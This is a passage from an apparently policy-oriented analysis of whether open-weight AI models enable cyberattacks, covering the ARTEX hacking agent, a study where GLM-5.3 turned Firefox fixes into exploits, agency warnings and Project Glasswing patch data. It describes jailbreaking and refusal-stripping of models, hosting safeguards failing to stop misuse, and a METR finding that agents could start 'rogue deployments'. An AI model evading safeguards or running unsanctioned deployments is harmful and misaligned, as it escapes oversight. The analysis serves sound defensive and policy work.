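Saxe expects criminals to avoid the hosting companies' monitoring by running open-weight models themselves and selling each other access, much as they already sell malware and stolen passwords. One group with a rack of chips could supply hundreds of customers without their own hardware.

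### Tools, skill and motive

A model needs a program that runs commands for it and feeds back the results to break into a network. Security professionals have built such programs to test their clients' defences, and several are free. The user sets a goal, and the program has the model split it into steps, run ordinary hacking tools, read the output and choose the next step, often working on many targets at once.

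ARTEX is the tool most in the news, and The Hacker News' *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government* (2026) gives its history. Its makers released it in July 2026, and the FBI has traced malicious use back to at least August. ARTEX disappeared from GitHub, the main site for sharing code, on 8 October after reports of abuse. Researchers later found 8,427 ARTEX control panels that had been exposed to the internet between June and late November, and 90% of them had first appeared after the takedown. Some belong to researchers and legitimate testers. Still, removing the original did little to stop ARTEX from spreading, and recalling published weights would do about as little.

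At least in June, attackers were limited more by skill than by access to capable models. Jason Baker of the security company GuidePoint told Axios that many of the AI-written exploits and malware then in circulation weren't very good, and that attackers could not yet use AI at scale as much as they wanted to. One reader of Saxe's article was surprised that DeepSeek's V4 models, already strong by then, had not caught on with criminals the way Claude Code had. The reader suspected this was because large models were hard to run privately and outside hosts might be monitoring their users.

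The delay between release and misuse also depends on motive, which is common in cybercrime because fraud and ransomware are profitable and attackers can easily try again after a failure. In biology, the laboratory trials had uncertain results and few people want to cause an epidemic. Both suggest a much longer delay, though nobody has good data on it.

### From a published fix to a working exploit

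Epoch AI's Firefox study is the clearest measurement of what a downloaded model can do to real software. It concerns the patch gap, the time between when a security fix is published and when it reaches users' computers. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, describes its published fixes as routine improvements to avoid drawing attention to them.

In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tried to imitate an unsophisticated hacker with limited resources. They gave GLM-5.3 a release of Firefox, some simple tools and only the information that was public on the day of that release. They told it to look for fixes that had not yet shipped and let it work alone for up to 48 hours. To succeed, it had to build a web page that would read a file from a visitor's computer and send it to the attacker without the visitor clicking on anything.

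GLM-5.3 exploited all six releases of Firefox that were current between 17 September and 26 October. The fastest exploit took 12 hours, and computing cost about $1,000 per release. For the most recent releases, the model needed an unpublished flaw as well as the published fix, and it found the same flaw unaided in every attempt, according to *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (Cornelißen, 2026). The researchers reported the flaw to Mozilla, which fixed it in the release of 27 October.

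The $1,000 covers a single attack after the preparation was done. The researchers spent more than $100,000 in total, including preliminary tests and building a realistic offline environment, or about $17,000 for each release they broke. A real attacker would probably pay between $1,000 and $17,000, since part of the total went on research that a criminal could skip. The attacker would also have to get people to visit the page.

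The same approach failed against Google's Chrome after about $100,000 of computing. Ament and colleagues don't take this as strong evidence that Chrome is safe, because better prompts or a stronger open-weight model might succeed.

Firefox and Chrome now ship updates every week. If a fix becomes visible at the start of a week and an exploit takes two days to build, attackers have about five days in which even people who update promptly are exposed. The researchers worry more about routers and phones, whose updates often take weeks or months. In August, a maintainer who works in the OCaml programming language proposed a fix and a scan followed within ten minutes, which shows that someone was already watching for fixes.

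Closed models could do similar work earlier. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview built 8 working exploits from 18 Firefox patches. It also produced 8 complete attacks from 21 patches to the core of Windows, whose source code is not public. These success rates aren't comparable with Epoch AI's, since Anthropic counted patches, while Epoch AI counted releases and let the model choose which fixes to work from. Ament and colleagues have not tried the Windows task on open-weight models.

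The study also tested whether hosting companies would block misuse. The researchers used GLM-5.3 through outside providers, including Z.ai, and no safeguard stopped them. They had described the work as a security exercise, but a criminal could do the same, and they otherwise behaved just as an attacker would.

### What the agencies have seen

On 24 November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC attributed the rise largely to the wide availability of tools like ARTEX, combined with either "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", who sell unauthorised access to closed models. Organisations in several sectors had reported incidents. Some attacks took services offline and others gave attackers a foothold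 for later, according to *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* (Faisal, 2026).

The NCSC added that none of the weaknesses involved were new and that the AI agents used standard tools available to a typical attacker. This fits its broader view, in *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), that AI changes the speed, scale and efficiency of attacks much more than their goals.

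In the first days of December, CISA said it had responded to "numerous" incidents involving such tools at federal agencies, state and local governments and critical infrastructure. It gave no count and didn't separate attempts from break-ins. *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), which the FBI issued on 5 December, dates the campaigns to at least October and adds law enforcement to the list of targets. ("Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI.) The FBI advises organisations to let their systems revoke stolen credentials and isolate affected machines automatically, because the attacks move faster than staff can respond. It announced no arrests and didn't name the groups responsible, as Skinner (2026) notes in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*.

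Companies have described two campaigns in more detail. Microsoft said Storm-0940, a group aligned with the Chinese state, used ARTEX after compromising the software company ConnectWise. The AI agents tried to sign in to cloud accounts at more than 2,250 organisations, and in several cases the group went from first contact to privileged access in under three hours. CrowdStrike, a security company, tied ARTEX to a China-based group that targeted more than 200 organisations, including foreign ministries, and planted malware at nine of them. In the campaigns documented so far, people still chose the targets and supervised the attacks.

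### How much of this comes from open weights?

The timing fits a role for open-weight models, but it fits other explanations just as well:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 16 June | GLM-5.2's weights come out |
| July | ARTEX and Kimi K3's weights come out |
| August | Earliest malicious use of ARTEX that the FBI has traced |
| 28 August | GLM-5.3's weights come out |
| September | The rise reported by the NCSC begins |
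| October | Campaigns against government and infrastructure, according to the FBI |

Strong open-weight models and a convenient free tool arrived within weeks of each other, so we can't use the dates to separate their effects. The FBI and CISA warnings identify the tools but not the models behind them. The NCSC mentions open models as one of two options but doesn't say what share each accounts for.

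Better evidence will be hard to get. *AI Security 2026* (2026), by the security company Sophos, explains that AI assistance often leaves no trace in a victim's records. In one case, Sophos could prove that attackers had used AI only because they had left their software on a device it could examine. AI companies can count misuse of their own models, but the law firm Mishcon de Reya points out that Anthropic's data leaves out attackers who choose open-weight models to avoid being watched. Both gaps probably hide more misuse of open-weight models than of closed ones.

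The attackers the NCSC described exploited old weaknesses with ordinary tools, which requires an agent to be persistent more than brilliant. GLM-5.2 was probably good enough for that, since it matched February's best closed models on AISI's narrow tasks. If so, the autumn attacks owe little to GLM-5.3's gains in exploit writing, and the open-weight release that mattered came in June or earlier. The NCSC's description also suggests that three months after GLM-5.3's release, attackers were making little visible use of its most dangerous new skill. Some attacks using it may have gone undetected, since victims are likely to miss an exploit for an unpatched browser.

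Open-weight models therefore plausibly contributed to the rise, mainly by making automated attacks cheap and hard to trace. Nobody yet knows whether they account for a tenth of it or most of it. Present evidence also doesn't justify attributing the two Chinese campaigns to open-weight models, because groups of that kind have other ways to get a strong model.

### Uncontrolled access before the open date

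Some attackers don't need to wait for open weights because they can buy access to a closed model from a reseller or steal the keys that companies use to access it. Sophos describes a flaw in LiteLLM, a program that many companies use to connect to several AI providers. Attackers exploited the flaw within 36 hours and targeted the databases where those keys are stored.

Resold or stolen access is less useful to an attacker than a copy of the weights, because the developer's controls still apply. Saxe stresses the risk of being logged, since if someone later discovers the attack, defenders can read the attacker's methods, aims and targets in the logs. He thinks this risk kept many attackers from using AI agents seriously until GLM-5.2 came out.

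Attackers who use a closed model also have to get past its safeguards. They need only one capable closed model with weak safeguards, so the least careful frontier developer matters more here than the most careful one. Theft of the weights would remove every control at once, as Meta's Llama leak did. Only the thieves would benefit unless they posted the weights online, in which case the capability would become openly available that day.

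Commey offers a simple way to combine these routes with slow uptake. Each attacker has an effective date:

*effective date = the earlier of (open arrival + uptake delay) and (first success by another route)*

GLM-5.3's level of exploit writing became openly available on 28 August. A criminal group that had no other access to that capability and took three months to learn to use the model would have an effective date in late November. A richer group that bought resold access to Fable 5 a month after its public release on 9 June, and found a way past its safeguards, would have an effective date of 9 July, seven weeks before the capability became openly available.

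Commey treats the time until another route succeeds as random, with a constant chance of success per unit of time. If that rate is *λ* per year, the chance of success within *t* years is

*P = 1 − e^(−λt)*

The rates for separate routes add up, so an attacker can be fairly likely to succeed by at least one of several unlikely routes. If three routes would each take three years on average, the average wait until the first succeeds is one year. Commey's baseline for sophisticated attackers is *λ* = 0.95, an average wait of just over a year. At that rate, an attacker would have a 31% chance of gaining the capability in the 143 days between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the release of GLM-5.3's weights. The rate is an illustrative assumption that nobody has measured. Only some attackers can use these routes, so this estimate doesn't settle whether the routes undermine the case for restricting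 models.

For most criminals, slow uptake probably matters more than early access to a capability, since few have the money or connections to get it early. Before they can use a new open-weight model, someone has to strip out its refusals, compress it and find chips to run it on, and attackers have to learn what it is good for. These steps may speed up at different rates, and much of the work carries over to later releases. Attackers who already run ARTEX or a similar tool could swap in a stronger model fairly easily, so the next big jump in open-weight hacking ability may reach victims faster than GLM-5.2's did.

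## Do closed models become useful for research before open models become dangerous?

The answer depends mostly on how much of the research AI must do to count as useful. About nine months before the weights of GLM-5.3 came out, closed models were already speeding up people who gave them clear tasks. GLM-5.3 was the first open-weight model to write exploits nearly as well as Mythos Preview. In the summer of 2026, within weeks of its release, Anthropic's model Claude was leading perhaps a quarter of the company's AI research. In late October, two months after the release, closed models still couldn't do the most important parts of AI research alone. In biology, the order looks worse at each of these levels, but the dates are much less certain.

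### Who expects which to come first

Anthropic's handling of Mythos Preview rests on the hopeful view that closed models become useful before open models become dangerous. The company announced the model on 7 April but kept it off the market and offered it for defensive work (Chmura, 2026, *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*). According to Fasano and colleagues, Anthropic expected other developers to reach the same ability eventually and wanted trusted defenders to have it first. Those defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. AISI also treats the lag as time for defenders with the best closed models to prepare, though it calls the window short. Carlsmith's "sweet spot" is a more ambitious version of this hope, in which AI speeds up safety research in general as well as the search for software flaws.

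Uren (2026), who writes a security newsletter, took the opposite view in June, arguing that progress in open-weight models had made the debate over restricting Mythos moot. The cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes (the intelligence alliance of the US, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) had just urged organisations to prepare for faster attacks. Uren took this as a sign that the agencies no longer thought anyone could keep strong hacking AI away from attackers, and he agreed. His conclusion was premature, because the best open-weight model that month, GLM-5.2, was still far behind Mythos Preview on CAISI's hacking tests. GLM-5.3's weights came out nine weeks later.

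Chmura expected weaker abilities to cause trouble. In April she predicted that attackers would soon exploit more known but unpatched flaws in common software, and the NCSC described similar attacks in November. If exploiting such flaws is enough to cause serious harm, open-weight models may become dangerous before any of them matches Mythos Preview.

A third group worries that companies would use most of the help from closed models to build stronger models, which could leave the world worse prepared even if closed models became useful for research early. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged AI companies in September to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" so that safety work could catch up.

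### How to tell when AI became useful for research

The simplest measure is the length of task a model can finish. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives METR's time horizons for software work. Claude Opus 3 managed tasks of about four minutes in March 2024, Claude Sonnet 3.7 about an hour and a half a year later, and Claude Opus 4.6 about 12 hours a year after that. METR put Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, near the limit of what its tasks could measure, so it can no longer use even its longest tasks to tell the best models apart. By this measure, closed models can now do a day or two of programming without help, though someone still has to decide that the task is worth doing.

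Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. The typical engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Code is also only one part of research, and a company can write eight times as much of it without its research going any faster.

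Surveys of the researchers give a lower estimate that is no easier to trust. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 research staff, and their median guess was that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they would without AI. The company thinks the real gain was somewhat smaller. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed the tools had made them about 20% faster. Models have improved too much since then for the slowdown to be informative, but the size of the misjudgement is a reason to discount polls. METR (2026) objected to a similar survey in an earlier Anthropic risk report for its small sample, coarse questions and framing.

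Anthropic also ran a more informative test of whether its models can do research. In April 2026 it gave a team of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. In a week, two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap between what the weak supervisor achieves by itself and what the strong model achieves when it trains on correct answers. The agents closed 97%, in 800 hours of combined work that cost about $18,000 in computing. They designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rule. The method also didn't carry over cleanly to full-size models. Even so, this is close to what Carlsmith hopes for, since the agents were doing safety research.

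Judgement is harder to test. Anthropic collected 129 moments from early 2026 when a researcher working with Claude had taken a wrong turn, and asked various models what they would have done next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, preferred Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion to the researcher's choice 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time. The test only included moments when the researcher had chosen badly, so 64% doesn't mean that Mythos Preview has better judgement than Anthropic's staff. The rise from 51% to 64% within five months is more interesting.

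### The 26% estimate and METR's outside check

In September 2026 Anthropic proposed that AI companies publish figures on how much of their research AI performs, how they divide their computing power, and how well people oversee AI agents. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports that Claude, under human supervision, led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February.

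This rating is closer than code counts to the definition of a research-useful capability, but Anthropic's own models produced it, and it covers only one company. The quarter of the work that AI leads may also provide much less than a quarter of the value, if that work is mostly routine.

From August to October, METR, an outside organization, had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff examining Anthropic's internal data, and they interviewed about 15 employees. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR thinks Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

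In the central measurement, scores on Anthropic's version of Epoch's capabilities index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data give 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowers the figure to 1.4. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If that simply means 80% of the extra speed, AI alone has raised the pace to about 1.8 times the old one. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR is confident that faster growth in training computation doesn't explain the change, but it thinks other causes mattered more in late 2025.

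Readers can't check most of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. AI also does best on well-specified tasks, so the doubling may not extend to the messier parts of research.

### Companies' own warning lines

AI companies set thresholds for when AI speeds up their research enough to be dangerous, and these could in principle supply a date. In its public August risk report, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and added that the true figure might plausibly be above two. METR calculated a speedup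 of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. These estimates are too close to the threshold to tell in which month Anthropic crossed it.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the models it had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thinks those models may already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Such thresholds are meant to trigger precautions, so models should cross them before AI does most of the research. Crossing one is therefore better evidence that AI is useful for research than that it can replace researchers.

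On the second point, METR says closed models have further to go. According to Globaia's summary, METR found that the speed-up comes mainly from AI assisting people. As of October, AI couldn't make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training a model, though researchers described "signs of life".

Mathematics is the strongest evidence against setting the bar that high. Retraction Watch reported that on 6 October OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems, and withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day over a sign error. In December djbinder's *Quantifying the mathocalypse* counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved in the previous six months, more than were resolved between 1992 and 2025. So AI can already do first-rate original research in one field. But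 mathematics is unusually suitable for AI because a proof needs no laboratory and a computer can often check it. Finding out whether a safety method works on a new model, or whether a vaccine protects people, requires running experiments and then arguing about what the results mean.

### Working out the research lead

All this gives four possible dates for the closed arrival of research-useful AI:

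- **Low.** AI does well-specified work that people set and check. The release of Claude Opus 4.5 on 24 November 2025 is a reasonable date, since METR's faster period begins around then. Claude succeeded at roughly a quarter of Anthropic's most open-ended programming tasks that month, against 76% in May 2026.
- **Middle.** AI multiplies what skilled researchers produce and can carry a project through to a goal they choose. Mythos Preview fits this description, so the date is 7 April 2026.
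- **High.** AI leads about a quarter of the research, or doubles its pace. METR's doubt about the July models and Anthropic's 26% for August put this between 15 July and 31 August 2026.
- **Full.** AI does the most important parts of research without people. This had not happened by 29 October 2026, when METR finished its work.

For exploit writing, the misuse-enabling capability arrived in a closed model, Mythos Preview, on 7 April and in an open-weight one, GLM-5.3, on 28 August, 143 days later. GLM-5.3 roughly matches Mythos Preview on Anthropic's main comparison. The Spanish-language article *GLM-5.3*, by Ariel Blanco, reports that GLM-5.3 produced 50 working exploits in 410 attempts, against 56 for Mythos Preview, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

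The research lead is then the time from each research date to 28 August. Opus 4.5 came out 134 days before Mythos Preview, so the lead at the low threshold is 134 + 143 = 277 days. At the middle threshold the same closed model supplies both abilities, so the lead equals the release lag of 143 days. At the high threshold the lead is between −3 and 44 days. At the full threshold it is already −62 days or lower and falls every day.

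Epoch's longer lag of six to seven months covers hacking in general. If that lag holds from 7 April, an open-weight model would match Mythos Preview's overall hacking ability between 7 October and 7 November 2026. This is an extrapolation, because Epoch measured the lag for GLM-5.3, not for the model that eventually matches Mythos Preview. Using the longer lag adds 40 to 71 days to every row.

For biology, the open date ranges from January 2026, when Moonshot released Kimi K2.5, to 16 June, when GLM-5.2 came out. The table gives the results in months, rounded. A minus sign means the dangerous ability became public first.

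| Research threshold | Closed arrival | Exploit writing, 143-day lag | Hacking in general, Epoch's lag | Biology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low: AI does set tasks | 24 November 2025 | +9 | +10 to +11 | +1 to +7 |
| Middle: AI runs projects for people | 7 April 2026 | +5 | +6 to +7 | −3 to +2 |
| High: AI leads a quarter | 15 July to 31 August 2026 | 0 to +1 | +1 to +4 | −8 to −1 |
| Full: AI works alone on the hardest parts | After 29 October 2026 | Below −2 | About 0 or lower | Below −4 |

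The length of the research lead in hacking depends much more on the choice of research threshold than on the choice of cyber lag estimate. Moving from the low threshold to the high one shortens the lead by about eight or nine months, while replacing the shorter lag with Epoch's lengthens it by one or two. People who disagree about whether the lead exists may therefore agree on every measurement and differ only on what counts as useful for research.

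Even small changes within the high threshold can change the sign. Suppose Claude led 1% of Anthropic's research in mid-February and 26% in mid-August, and suppose the odds of its leading a given piece of work grew at a constant rate in between. The odds went from 1:99 to 26:74, a factor of about 35 in six months. To reach 10%, or odds of 1:9, they had to grow 11-fold, which takes

*6 × log 11 / log 35 ≈ 4 months*

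and puts the date in mid-June, ten weeks before GLM-5.3's weights came out. By the same reasoning Claude would have led half the work by early October, about six weeks after them. Two points don't establish a curve, and the February figure was only "under 1%", but starting from 0.5% moves both dates by less than two weeks. A person who wants AI to lead a tenth of the research sees a lead of more than two months, and one who wants half sees none.

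The biology column assumes that dates for AI research can stand in for dates for biology, an assumption the hacking column doesn't need. But the work that would protect people from an epidemic is mostly biological. Judged by the same tests that raised the alarm, closed models became useful to virologists by 16 April 2025, when OpenAI released o3, which gives a lead of nine to fourteen months. That lead follows almost by definition, though, because a model that troubleshoots experiments well enough to worry companies can also help a vaccine laboratory. It shows that biologists had help early, but not that they had time to turn it into stockpiled vaccines or better diagnostics, and a year is short for either.

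The date when open models became dangerous is also debatable. Blanco reports that on 6 October, more than five weeks after GLM-5.3's release, Nathan Lambert pointed out that nobody had publicly attributed a severe attack to the model. Lambert thought this weakened the case for banning open models. If "dangerous" means that serious harm has followed, open models haven't become dangerous yet, and every entry in the exploit column should be larger. But victims often can't tell which model was used to attack them, so five weeks without a public attribution is only modest evidence that no serious harm occurred.

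### Developers get the models first

The dates so far mostly come from public announcements. Companies use their models before announcing them, which lengthens only their own research lead. At the middle threshold, the lead was 185 days for Anthropic's staff, 143 for the selected defenders in Project Glasswing, and 80 for everyone who had to wait for Fable 5, including university AI safety groups and volunteers who maintain widely used software.

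Internal use before release is common. For a review published in mid-2026, METR examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that agents at AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge. A company that relies on internal models to lengthen the lead therefore takes on this risk during those weeks, and some of its safety researchers will be busy managing it.

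Companies also choose how to use their early access. METR's estimate covers how fast Anthropic improves its models' capabilities, and there seems to be no comparable estimate for safety research or defensive tools. If companies published how they divide their computing power, as Anthropic proposes, the figures would show how much of their lead they use for defence.

Faster AI research can also change both terms of the formula. Suppose at last year's pace open-weight models are six months from a dangerous ability and closed models are eight months from a research ability. The lead is 6 − 8 = −2 months. If AI doubles the pace at closed companies only, they need four months and the lead becomes 6 − 4 = +2 months. If it doubles the pace for open-weight developers too, the lead is 3 − 4 = −1 month.

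So far the second case looks more likely than the first. Z.ai already uses agents to write and check its training exercises, and closed models have not pulled further ahead this year. Epoch AI puts this year's average lag in general ability at four months. But METR found the acceleration at Anthropic, and its estimate was smaller when it included other developers. If that difference is real and lasts, Anthropic's research lead should widen.

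### Research needs many copies and misuse may need one

Research still takes time after a research-capable model arrives. Anthropic argues that most progress in AI is incremental: researchers scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again. The speed of this work depends on how many experiments they can run at once, and running many takes a great deal of computing power.

In Anthropic's safety project, agents needed 800 hours and $18,000 to nearly solve one problem under artificial conditions. If protecting against a new ability took 100 projects of that size, the agents would need 80,000 hours. A group running 20 agents around the clock would take 167 days, longer than the 143-day lag. A company running 1,000 would take a little over three days, if the projects don't depend on each other. Both would pay $1.8 million, which Anthropic could easily afford but most university departments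 could not.

Attackers need less than defenders do. One exploit can be enough for an attacker, and GLM-5.3's Firefox exploits cost about $1,000 each once the researchers had done the preparation. Defenders have to deal with all the flaws, and Glasswing found more than 10,000. According to Anthropic, the slow step in cyber defence is now patching vulnerabilities rather than finding them. Running more copies of a model can't make organisations such as hospitals install updates sooner.

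So the table makes defenders with little computing power look better off than they are. It is more accurate for the big AI companies, which have far more computing power than attackers and can, if they choose, do months of research in days. Some kinds of misuse also need many copies of a model. The Chinese campaign against more than 2,250 organisations involved a lot of automated work, and an attacker doing that with a very large model has to rent or own the chips. In biology, computing power limits neither side much, since both a weapon-maker and a vaccine team spend most of their time in the laboratory.

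### Open-weight models are research tools too

One objection to this framing is that an open-weight model's useful and dangerous abilities become public on the same day, so it makes little sense to ask which comes first. A model that can write exploits can also find and fix flaws, and one that can troubleshoot a virus experiment can help a legitimate laboratory.

Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 as a challenge to Anthropic's decision to restrict access to Mythos, and that the company said small security teams and open-source developers should also have advanced defensive tools. Outsiders can't do some research on closed models at all. AISI points out that some safety work, including some by its own Model Transparency team, requires access to the weights.

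According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded to the launch within three days by warning about open-weight models with near-state-of-the-art hacking skills. Both companies were defending the way they sell their models.

The reply is right that the two abilities are hard to separate, and the middle row of the table already reflects this. Mythos Preview was both the dangerous model and the research model, so the research lead was the same as the release lag. But this doesn't make the lead longer. A small security team that gets GLM-5.3 on 28 August gets it on the same day as the criminals. The team may still be better off than with no model, and it will certainly be better off than if only the criminals had one, but it gets no time to search its software before they can.

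Hacking skill and the general ability that research needs don't always spread at the same speed. CAISI estimates that GLM-5.2 was about two months closer to the closed frontier in hacking than in general ability. Moonshot's Kimi K3, by contrast, was strong in general but poor at exploits, and Moonshot then filtered security data out of the training data for K3's successor. A developer therefore has some influence over which ability it publishes first, though Moonshot's filter removed only a small part of the hacking skill.

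A delay of a few months may also matter more to researchers than to criminals. R&D World reports that Anthropic's Fable 5.1, released on 1 September, scored 52.6% on Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific research tasks, against 24.7% for Fable 5, released less than three months earlier. Anthropic supplied the scores and puts the standard error at about four points, so the gain is far too large to be noise. If scores like these carry over to real laboratories, a researcher whose tools are three months old loses a lot. A criminal who breaks into badly maintained networks with standard tools loses much less, because a model from June can already do that.

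## Does holding a capability back buy useful time?

Anthropic held back Mythos Preview, which gave its chosen defenders up to 143 days with the model before GLM-5.3's weights came out. Companies that could change their own software fixed many flaws in that time. Open-source projects, which often depend on volunteers, had patched at most about a sixth of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them by then. The delay was useful, but defenders found flaws much faster than they could fix them.

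### What defenders did with the time

Project Glasswing began in April with about 50 organisations that build or maintain software many others depend on. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more on 2 June. Most of the first partners each found hundreds of serious flaws within a month, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs in its main systems, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one release of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found two releases earlier with Claude Opus 4.6.

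Even so, that autumn GLM-5.3 built working exploits for six releases of Firefox, mostly by studying fixes that had not yet reached users. Defenders therefore need to deliver fixes quickly as well as write them quickly.

Anthropic also searched more than 1,000 open-source projects itself. When Claude finds a possible flaw, an outside security firm usually reproduces it and judges how serious it is. Someone then reports it to the project's maintainers, who have to publish a fix, and users have to install it. The outside firms check only a small part of what Claude finds, and maintainers fix only a small part of what is reported to them.

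The earliest of the table's three counts comes from Coopersmith (2026), *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. The second comes from *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* by Garrity (2026), who checked Anthropic's figures around the end of August, close to the day GLM-5.3's weights came out. The last comes from the dashboard Anthropic (2026) updated on 2 November.

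| Date in 2026 | Possible flaws found | Reported to maintainers | Known to be patched | Patched share of those reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May | 23,019 | 1,596 | 97 | 6% |
| Around the end of August | 26,153 | About 2,560 | 202 or 421 | 8% or 16% |
| 2 November | 37,966 | 5,087 | 629 | 12% |

Anthropic's dashboard counted 421 patches for August, but its itemised list showed 202, and Garrity could not reconcile the two figures. By either count, maintainers had fixed less than 2% of everything Claude had flagged when an open-weight model with similar exploit-writing skill arrived.

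On the higher count, maintainers patched about three flaws a day both before and after the end of August. Anthropic's reports averaged 21 a day between May and November. By November, 4,458 reports were still unpatched, and maintainers would need almost four years to clear them at their patching rate.

That calculation overstates the problem, because maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it and many of the reports were recent. Some reports also matter less than Claude's ratings suggest. Garrity found that, among findings maintainers had also rated, Claude called 91.5% serious and the maintainers agreed on only 51.3%. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the download tool curl, looked at five findings from Mythos and found that one was a real vulnerability. However, outside firms confirmed 94.2% of the findings they had reviewed by November, though their count includes real bugs that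 maintainers may never bother to fix.

People are the main reason for the delay. Anthropic says a serious bug takes two weeks to patch on average, and that some maintainers, already swamped by poor AI-written bug reports, asked it to slow down its reporting. The security industry usually gives maintainers up to 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it. Only flaws reported by 30 May could have had the full 90 days before GLM-5.3's weights came out.

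Companies fixed flaws in their own code much faster. In three weeks, business customers used Claude Opus 4.7, a model on general sale, to patch more than 2,100 flaws. So having people with the authority and time to make changes probably mattered more than having the strongest model. In July the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse to help with the sorting, which checks AI-found flaws and passes them to the organisations that need to act. Commey notes that the announcement gave no figures on how quickly anyone fixes them.

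### Vetted access and a two-week hold

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored well below Mythos Preview in CAISI's test of exploit writing, the skill that worried Anthropic most. Some sceptics doubted that there was much to hold back, and Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports their argument that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of hacking tests.

OpenAI and Anthropic both now require organisations to register before using the models most capable of writing exploits. OpenAI offers GPT-5.5-Cyber, which it made more permissive in June. Anthropic sells Fable 5 to the public and, according to Baptista and Chen, gives only vetted organisations Mythos 5, the same model without its hacking safeguards. Under this arrangement, everyone gets the underlying model at once, and the companies hold back only the version without safeguards. How long this delays misuse therefore depends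 on how well the public version's safeguards work. OpenAI does not seem to have published a count of fixes like Anthropic's, so its programme is harder to judge.

Z.ai's hold on GLM-5.3 was much shorter. It kept the weights back for two weeks after announcing the model, saying it needed to test it and strengthen its controls. Meanwhile, according to Axios, it gave selected security partners access in controlled environments. A researcher at Concordia AI said this was, as far as they knew, the first time a Chinese lab had publicly justified a delayed weight release on safety grounds. *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) reports that Z.ai also added protections to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and trained it to reject malicious tasks. Only the training carries over to the released weights, and simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's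 safeguards in most of Anthropic's tests.

Z.ai's hold lasted two weeks, which is also the average time a maintainer needs to patch one serious bug. A partner who found a flaw on the first day could expect a fix on the last day, and users would still have had to install it. The hold gave Z.ai time to evaluate the model, but it can have done little to protect software that other people maintain.

### How long a head start has to be

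Commey's *Who Does Withholding Delay?* considers a defender-first period, in which chosen defenders get a model before its weights become public. The period is useful only if those defenders finish putting protection in place before the public release and before serious attackers get an equivalent model another way, such as through theft or distillation.

Suppose defenders finish at a constant rate *μ* per year, attackers find a substitute at rate *λ*, and the period lasts *τ* years. The chance density of defenders finishing at time *t* is *μe^(−μt)*, and the chance that attackers still have no substitute then is *e^(−λt)*. Adding up the product of the two from the start to *τ* gives

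*P = μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))*

Commey assumes that defenders need about five months on average (*μ* = 2.5) and attackers just over a year (*λ* = 0.95). The middle column below uses those values. The last column shows the result if defenders need two years.

| Length of the period | Chance that defenders finish first, if they need 5 months | If they need 2 years |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days, as for GLM-5.3 | 9% | 2% |
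| 143 days, as for Mythos Preview | 54% | 15% |
| 1 year | 70% | 26% |
| No public release | 72% | 34% |

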